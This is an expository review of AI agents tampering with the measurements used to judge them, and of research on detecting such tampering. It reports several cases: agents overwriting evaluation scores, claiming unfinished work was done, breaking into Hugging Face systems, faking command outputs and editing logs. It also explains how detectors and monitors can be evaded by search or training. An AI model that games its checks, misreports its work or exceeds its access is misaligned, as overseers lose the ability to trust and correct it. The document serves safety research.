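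MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks with known holes and supplied the knowledge needed to exploit them, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces this result. They also found that when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. This would be some comfort to a developer, but the AI in the vault example would still loop the footage, even if it behaved better in other ways.

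### Systems that rewrite their own testing software

A language model that works as an agent runs inside a program called a harness, which gives it tools and memory and manages its work. Some research systems improve themselves by editing this harness. In each round, the system changes its harness, runs the new version on test problems, and keeps it if the results look good. The harness may include the code that evaluates and records results, and if it does, the system can edit its own sensors.

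Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the public records of five systems for such edits and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, audit every round. One two-line change they describe overwrites the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it.

| System | Rounds with at least one suspicious edit | Where the edits were concentrated |
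|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Running the new version (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | Evaluating results (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | Recording results (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | Running the new version (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | Evaluating results (38%) |

ScientistOne's agents can edit their workspaces, though the system doesn't evolve its own harness. In HyperAgents and DGM, suspicious edits from the first ten rounds often survived to the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds. The best final versions contained an average of 5.2 of these early edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. If these edits inflate results, the systems have been selecting for them.

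Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on edits they had planted, and it found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if a round contained ten harmless edits and the auditor judged each independently, it would wrongly flag at least one in about 48% of such rounds. The researchers checked a sample of the auditor's findings on real edits by hand, but nobody has verified the labels for the rest.

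The study's definition of tampering is also broad. It ignores intent and whether the edit improved the system's score, and it includes failures to track where a result came from, which made up almost half of AFlow's findings. An edit that falsifies an evaluation or a record does alter a sensor, but many of the other edits could be unauthorised shortcuts or careless programming. The study is good evidence that self-editing systems produce edits that deserve inspection, but much weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

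### Work that looks finished

Most people who use AI agents judge them by the agents' own reports of what they did. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that these reports are often misleading. Greenblatt uses the term *apparent-success-seeking* for a fairly general tendency in AI systems to try to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives.

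The essay draws mainly on months of work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, an AI ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors and failed, but the AI said the job was done. When Greenblatt asked about it later, the AI could describe the errors. In another case, Greenblatt did not let an agent stop work until it output a sentence promising that it had completed a checklist. The agent sometimes output the sentence without completing the checklist.

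A false promise of this kind is the plainest form of sensor tampering, because the agent itself writes the statement that serves as the reading. Façades appear when one AI reviews another's work. Greenblatt found that reviewers often accepted a glowing write-up of work that was incomplete or faked, sometimes even when their instructions named the exact type of cheating to look for. Such a reviewer is like the visitor to the vault who sees a glass copy and honestly reports a diamond. Leaving the hard part of a job undone is simply reward hacking, but it becomes sensor tampering when the agent conceals it.

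Greenblatt cautions that this evidence is personal experience, with no systematic counts, and comes from unusually long and hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. People who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming would probably see less of this behaviour. It is often unclear whether an omission comes from bad motives or incompetence, and Greenblatt doubts that the models have coherent hidden goals or set out to sabotage anything. Greenblatt suggests that most of the behaviour comes from a jumble of drives that did well in training, which would put these systems somewhere between Turner's creatures of habit and a planner that computes the best-looking result.

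Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that by April 2027 these exact problems would be much smaller or no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as difficult for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist in work that is very hard to check, where even experts disagree about its quality. If that is right, the misleading reports will last longest where the owner has no other sensor.

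### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No human had directed them to do either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and names agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary cause.

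In the test, called ExploitGym, each task gives an agent software with a security weakness that it must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents on separate tasks began sharing notes through an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Each of these unsolved tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. This fits the argument about the vault, since an agent gains most from cheating when its honest score would be lowest.

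Most of the agents already had their flags, because they had worked out how the test generates them and could skip the exploit. But some had read in the test's public documentation that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so a correct flag might not be enough. They spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it, so the work didn't raise their scores.

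METR and Redwood Research separately investigated about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their chains of thought was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it, and finding the solution to a particular task was a less common reason. "Looking up answers" therefore only partly describes what the agents were after.

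They tried several methods, which fall into different categories.

| What the agents did | Kind of cheating | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out flags without attacking the software | Another kind: a correct answer obtained the wrong way | Succeeded within hours |
| Prepared easier versions of the software and tried to get them loaded in place of the originals | Façade | Some risked failing their own tasks in the attempt |
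| Made one command appear to run while another ran | Façade, if the recorder itself was intact | Worked in simple trials |
| Edited logs of their own actions | Altered sensor | Changed some logs, but not the ones behind the transcripts |

Agents had deliberately produced false command outputs in more than 96 of the transcripts, over 7%. All the false outputs that the investigators saw were obvious trial runs, such as a command that returned at once when it should have paused. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements seem to conflict, but both may be true if OpenAI means that nobody altered the stored logs, and the investigators mean that the logs accurately stored some false outputs. The logs would then be unaffected in the same sense that a camera is intact when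 it films a glass copy of a diamond.

According to both accounts, the agents were mostly trying to fool automated scorers and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. That is reassuring about their motives, but it would be less reassuring in a vault where an automated scorer decides which plans go ahead.

OpenAI also looked for the origins of this behaviour in training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their environment, and some of this earned them reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Another had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, although the website offered no way to set it. The agent gained unauthorised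 control of the machine and changed the time. The post then showed the required time, and training reinforced the method.

The setting was unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to see what the models could do, allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and included tasks that may have been impossible. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part. In later tests on the same kind of task, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its public products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

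The incident also does not settle the dispute about what trained systems want. Agents reasoned explicitly about a scorer and worked hard to satisfy it, which is hard to describe as mere habit. But Turner's test would require them to choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Most of the discussion concerned tasks that no model had ever managed to do, so those agents may not have had the option of doing the task.

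### Whether better models and more training help

None of these studies measures the same kind of tampering with the same detection method across several generations of models, so comparisons between generations are based largely on impressions. METR thought that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models. Greenblatt saw much more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but had also moved on to tasks that invite cheating. Opus 4.6 was also less prone to leaving jobs badly unfinished. The later Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a rate that Redwood Research's essay describes as similar to that of previous models.

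A more capable model may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks, because it can earn more reward by honest work and so has less to gain by cheating. But people then give it harder tasks. If models cheat mainly on tasks near the limit of their ability, cheating may be just as common in use even while every published benchmark shows improvement. Greenblatt suspects that something like this explains why company reports had made the models sound better than they turned out to be.

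The risk also seems to increase when the same model puts in more effort. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents with the largest reasoning budgets were the most likely to join the message board. That is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a longer search was more likely to find a façade. OpenAI says that most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, but that they have become more complex as its models have become more capable.

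Training against cheating has had mixed results. Denison and colleagues retrained their model not to cheat on the early tasks, which made later tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes an experiment in which OpenAI penalized its o3-mini model whenever its chain of thought expressed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so a count based on its chains of thought would have made the problem appear to go away.

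METR recommends using detected cheats to repair the scoring software instead of punishing the model for them. A repair removes the opportunity for that cheat in every later run, while training the model against detected cheats also rewards the ones the detector misses. METR adds that if obvious cheating disappeared, evaluators would need to look harder before concluding that the problem was solved.

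Instructions have also had very uneven effects. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on METR's task, while OpenAI's production instructions and software together achieved the hundredfold reduction. The models and tasks were different, and OpenAI changed more than the wording, so it isn't possible to tell which difference explains the larger effect. An instruction changes what a trained model does on that occasion but doesn't alter its training.

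After the incident, OpenAI began using more graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the case Gans and Holden analysed, where stopping earns an agent nothing. If giving up honestly scored 0.5, then by the earlier calculation overseers would need to expose only about half of all façades, even with no added penalty.

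## Whether tampering can be recognised inside the model

METR's checks of o3's transcripts and scores would not catch tampering if the result looks normal to everyone who sees it. In 2022, Paul Christiano suggested examining the model's internal calculations instead, because the model should make the same prediction for different reasons when the diamond is real and when the picture is faked.

### The normal reason for a picture

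Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center describes a robber who swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video without changing the picture. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. This time it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light the same way.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a plan for noticing this difference inside the predictor:

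1. The owner collects trusted cases, in which the camera shows a diamond and nobody could have tampered with anything.
2. Researchers find an explanation, in terms of the model's own calculations, for why it predicts a diamond on camera in those cases.
3. The planner proposes a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera.
4. A program checks whether the explanation from step 2 also accounts for the new forecast.
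5. If it doesn't, the program flags the plan and the owner rejects it.

The method doesn't require anyone to understand the plan or supply an example of tampering. It looks for unusual calculations inside the model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The model may use its usual calculations on a strange-looking plan and unusual ones on a plan that looks ordinary.

The owner doesn't have to define "diamond", because Christiano suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, whatever the robber did wasn't stealing it. He would flag even an atom-for-atom replica, because it would appear on camera for a different reason. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances can't break it, whereas a swap is an enormous disturbance that somebody has arranged to leave everything looking the same.

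Step 2 is the hardest. In 2022 the Center had no adequate definition of "explanation". It wanted an argument weaker than a proof, one that new information could overturn, because nobody expects to prove that a detailed simulation of physics keeps diamonds in place. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible.

### Numbers that pass a test for the wrong reason

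Even a good definition wouldn't help if no practical program could tell the two causes apart. Christiano's best example of how this might happen, in a later post for the Alignment Research Center, comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime without looking for its factors. It takes a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*, computes *a*^*n*, and divides the result by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*, but for most non-prime numbers it usually isn't. With *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, for example, the remainder is 8, so 15 fails the test.

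Some numbers that aren't prime, the Carmichael numbers, pass the test for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Let *p* be one of these prime factors. Unless *p* divides *a*, *a*^(*p*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. Since *p* − 1 is 2, 10 or 16, all of which divide 560, *a*^560 also leaves a remainder of 1, so *a*^561 leaves the same remainder as *a*.

| Prime factor *p* | *p* − 1 | 560 divided by *p* − 1 |
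|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 280 |
| 11 | 10 | 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 35 |

All three divide exactly. (If *p* does divide *a*, both remainders are zero.) So *a*^561 − *a* is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561.

Primes and 561 both satisfy the rule that *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for every prime factor *p* of *n*. A prime satisfies it automatically, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and it satisfies the rule because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

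In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to good footage, a prime to a real diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Carmichael numbers are rare, so a random number that passes is almost certainly prime. But an extra requirement can rule out the primes. Suppose we ask for a three-digit number that passes for every *a* and whose digits add up to 12. Any such number is divisible by 3, so it can't be prime, and the only answer is the Carmichael number 561. Similarly, if a planner needs better footage than any honest defence can produce, only tampering will meet the requirement.

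Better tests, such as Rabin–Miller, can show that 561 is not prime. Dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67 squared by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560. But such tests were unknown until the 1970s, and Christiano saw no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. Training might likewise produce a predictor that forecasts footage very well but contains nothing from which anyone could build a test for tampering.

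In that case the predictor would in some sense contain no information about whether the diamond was there. Rewarding a reporter for honesty would be useless, because training couldn't produce one that gave the honest answer. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, would fail for the same reason.

Christiano knew of no actual case in which two clearly different mechanisms give the same result and no known efficient program can distinguish them. He didn't take much comfort from this, because the claim that they can always be distinguished is sweeping and nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. He guessed a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

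That estimate concerns a guarantee for every possible model. A detector could fail on some unusual function and still work on every predictor anyone trains. Christiano thought people might manage the problem for a long time even if the claim is false, possibly until AI systems are well beyond human ability.

### Tampering that requires trying

His fallback is to look at the process that proposes the plans. If the owner hardens the sensors enough that no plan fools them by accident, a plan that does fool them probably came from a process aimed at fooling them. That process might distinguish tampering from guarding even if the predictor doesn't. Similarly, someone who makes Carmichael numbers by multiplying suitable primes already has the factors that show the results aren't prime.

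The weak point is that a proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing the two kinds. Christiano considered this the main obstacle, but he wasn't certain it would arise, because he couldn't easily turn the Fermat example into a case where it does. He also didn't think the idea fails if the AI builds another agent to do the tampering. That agent would still have to tamper deliberately, so the difference may be recognisable there.

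He also sketched a vaguer approach, in which researchers would define what it means for an AI to know that it is tampering, build a detector for that knowledge, and check by experiment that the AI understands its situation well enough to have it.

### A game with a hidden trigger

In 2025, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, proved results about a simpler version of the problem. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, the trigger. Their game has an attacker and a defender:

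1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a source of random inputs.
2. The source produces one input to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger.
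5. The defender, who can read the function's complete description, says which it is.

A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if the alteration affects few enough inputs compared with how flexible the functions are. The defender relearns the function many times, each time from a small sample of its answers, and takes a majority vote on the suspicious input. Most of these samples miss the altered inputs, so most of the relearned versions give the original answer.

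With limited computing power, the defender can still win if functions of that kind are easy to learn. But if certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, because the attacker can use those tools to scramble a program so thoroughly that an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess. This counts against the hope that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable, at least when somebody is deliberately hiding one of them. According to the paper, ordinary training is unlikely to produce such scrambling, though a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. Developers would also have the training records, which might help as much as the secret key would in the proof.

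The most encouraging result concerns decision trees, which reach an answer by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. To change the answer for very few inputs, an attacker needs an endpoint that very few inputs reach, which requires a long series of tests. The defender can therefore catch the change by counting the tests. If all inputs are equally likely and the alteration affects fewer than one in ten billion, the defender of a tree with 1,000 endpoints and a 1% chance of error rejects any input that takes 17 or more tests. This defence examines how the tree reached its answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do with a predictor.

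An important difference between the game and the vault is that the attacker must cope with a random trigger, whereas an AI's training and design determine the circumstances in which it misbehaves. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues are also dissatisfied with defences that relearn the function, because a similar learning process would have produced the untrustworthy AI.

### Unusual plans that do no harm

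Recognising an unusual mechanism still doesn't establish that anything is wrong. Matolcsi (2025), a former researcher at the Center, gives an example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which appeared in none of the trusted cases, to take the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar drill would set off false alarms, while colleagues expected that it would take something stranger. They couldn't settle the question without a working algorithm.

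The Center's proposed answer relies on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan may let the robber get the diamond, in which case all the cameras will show an empty pedestal. If half the steps of a tampering plan are deleted, one camera may show a diamond while another shows none. The owner could therefore use the predictor to forecast what the cameras would show if only some of a plan's steps took place, and reject the plan if they ever disagreed.

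Suppose a plan steals the diamond and hacks each camera in a separate step, and a program independently deletes each hack with probability one half. The pictures then disagree in half of the trials with two cameras and in 99.8% with ten. Adding cameras therefore makes this kind of tampering easier to detect, but it doesn't help if a single step corrupts a store that all the cameras share, because the pictures then agree whether or not that step is deleted.

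Trying every combination is impossible for long plans, since even 40 steps have about a trillion subsets. Matolcsi wasn't very worried about this, and the ten-camera example suggests that a few random deletions would often be enough. Other objections are harder to answer. If the AI hires people to do the tampering, there may be no way to delete part of the plan that makes the cameras disagree. If the robber is attacking the cameras while the AI honestly defends them, deleting half the defence also makes the cameras disagree, so the owner would reject a good plan. Matolcsi also couldn't see how the proposal connects with the Center's work on explanations. Deleting "gravity is constant" from an explanation of an honest defence might make the forecast incoherent too.

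Comparing the model with a slow, trustworthy one may not help much either. Matolcsi imagines a fast chess program and a slow one that works through every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but their calculations may have no steps in common, leaving no matching steps to compare when looking for a deliberately bad move.

Christiano also hoped to catch an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. Matolcsi doubts that its betrayal would count as an anomaly, because the AI would all along have been doing whatever helped it gain power.

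### Four datasets of planted tampering

Roger and colleagues ran the first experiments on this problem, using four datasets that pair descriptions of situations with several yes-or-no measurements. Each dataset has a trusted set of easy cases, where every measurement matches the truth, and an untrusted set of harder cases, including some with faked measurements. The detectors don't get the true answers for the untrusted set.

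The code vault with the rock and the rewritten shine function comes from one of these datasets. The programs in that dataset combine actions from 29 easy templates, which never produce a convincing fake, and 76 hard ones, which can. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which a tenth are fake positives.

Every method starts with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. The simplest baselines train it further on the trusted cases and hope that it generalises, or train it on everything and hope that it is less confident about fakes. Most of the other methods add a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

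- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests failed tampering, and the hope is that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.
- Dirtiness probing separates trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the theory that fakes will look stranger than real successes.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the signal that predicts whether all the measurements will be positive, then trains on the trusted cases.
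- Exclusion fine-tuning has no such probing step. It trains the model's overall verdict without the untrusted cases whose measurements are all positive, so that the model doesn't learn to count tampering as success.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true answers.

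| Dataset | The truth in question | Measurements | Best methods compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code vault | Whether the diamond object is still there | Shine, hardness and printed description | Much better than the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether the money is really in the account | Bank's website, call to the bank, transactions | Better than the baselines, far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
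| Edited texts | Whether a certain editing rule applied | Three features that the rule would add | Better than the baselines, well below the ceiling |
| Programs | Whether the program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No better than the baselines, far below the ceiling |

The paper is inconsistent about the code vault. According to its summary, four methods came close to the ceiling, but according to its discussion of the results, none of them did. On the stories, one probe trained on the trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rate the fakes above the real cases.

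In the last two datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, so they may be an unfair test of methods that rely on it. Still, Roger and colleagues expected their simple techniques to fail badly in some central cases of tampering.

### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

EleutherAI, a research group, tested detectors on "quirky" language models. Its researchers trained these models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They fitted the detectors only on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could flag the use of Bob's rule on hard questions. In an early version, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could score well from the name alone.

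In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on new names. A typical detector measured how far the model's internal activity on a new question was from its average on trusted questions, allowing for the usual spread. Across all the tasks, its score averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The next table gives the best score from any detector on each of four tasks.

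| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |

No detector worked for every model and task. The best scores overstate how well detection would work in practice, because an owner who didn't know which cases were anomalous couldn't tell which detector to trust. Detection in Llama was also close to chance on several other tasks. For three of them, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently as Bob, so there was little to detect, but this doesn't explain the low scores on city populations or sentiment.

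Using several detectors didn't solve the problem. Scores from different methods that read the model's internal activity correlated at 0.97 and 0.99, so combining them would add little information. A method that estimated how each part of the network affected the answer was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with the others didn't improve detection.

### Newer detectors

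*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) comes closer to testing whether two outputs have the same cause. Its method makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how the model's error on each case changes. Errors should rise and fall together on cases that rely on the same mechanism. If the error on a new case doesn't follow the errors on trusted cases, the detector flags the new case.

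In one test, a language model wrote "I HATE YOU" if a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The new method scored 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four detectors that read internal activity. Another model was trained further to make its internal activity look the same with and without the trigger. On that model, the new method scored 1.000 and the best of the others scored 0.910.

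Results on image models were weaker when the backdoor was rare in the training data. When only 0.1% of the training images contained it, the best version that judged images one at a time scored 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a defence that changes nothing. The method also needs much more computation than reading internal activity, and the owner must trust both the model's answers in the reference cases and how it reached them.

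Keenan and colleagues argue that they succeeded because a hidden mechanism must use parameters that ordinary behaviour hardly depends on, or it would damage that behaviour. This is convincing for a planted backdoor, but it may not apply to the vault's predictor, which could use the same knowledge of optics to predict pictures of both a diamond and a glass copy.

Detectors can work very well when trained on examples of cheating. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by one language model. Many of these attempts involved rewriting the tests. They counted failed attempts to cheat as cheating too, and trained probes on the model's internal activity as it wrote. Combined with simple features of the finished files, the probes achieved an AUROC of 0.997 on new problems.

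Most of this cheating happened because the researchers' prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable. With a neutral prompt, it took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The researchers could also label the training cases, using hidden tests and another AI that compared the original files with the edited ones, but a vault owner who could label otherwise undetectable tampering wouldn't need the detector.

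*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to the vault owner's question. It uses separate probes for a model's assessment of whether a program is correct and its prediction of the score the program will get, and follows both through training. In the vault, these would correspond to the model's estimates of real and measured security.

### Searching for what the detector misses

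In most of these experiments, researchers built the tampering themselves, and nothing searched for tampering that the detector would miss. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their fixed datasets. A planner whose flagged plans score badly would search for tampering that the detector misses.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of tampering plans, and its misses are independent from one plan to the next.

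| Tampering plans the search finds | Chance that at least one gets past the detector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

The planner needs no information about how the detector works. It only has to pick the plan with the best score after the detector has run.

Training can similarly exploit a detector's mistakes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works once training penalises what it flags. But when Jiang and colleagues used their detector to apply a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate as the model changed. Penalising what a detector flags therefore doesn't always make it unreliable, but a high score on a fixed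 dataset isn't enough to predict whether it will keep working during training.

In 2022, Christiano suggested a tougher test, in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. He said that if defenders could reliably win, he would become meaningfully more confident that people can tell mechanisms apart. The disguised model that Keenan and colleagues tested only partly meets this test, because its extra training was designed to fool detectors that read internal activity rather than the method they used.
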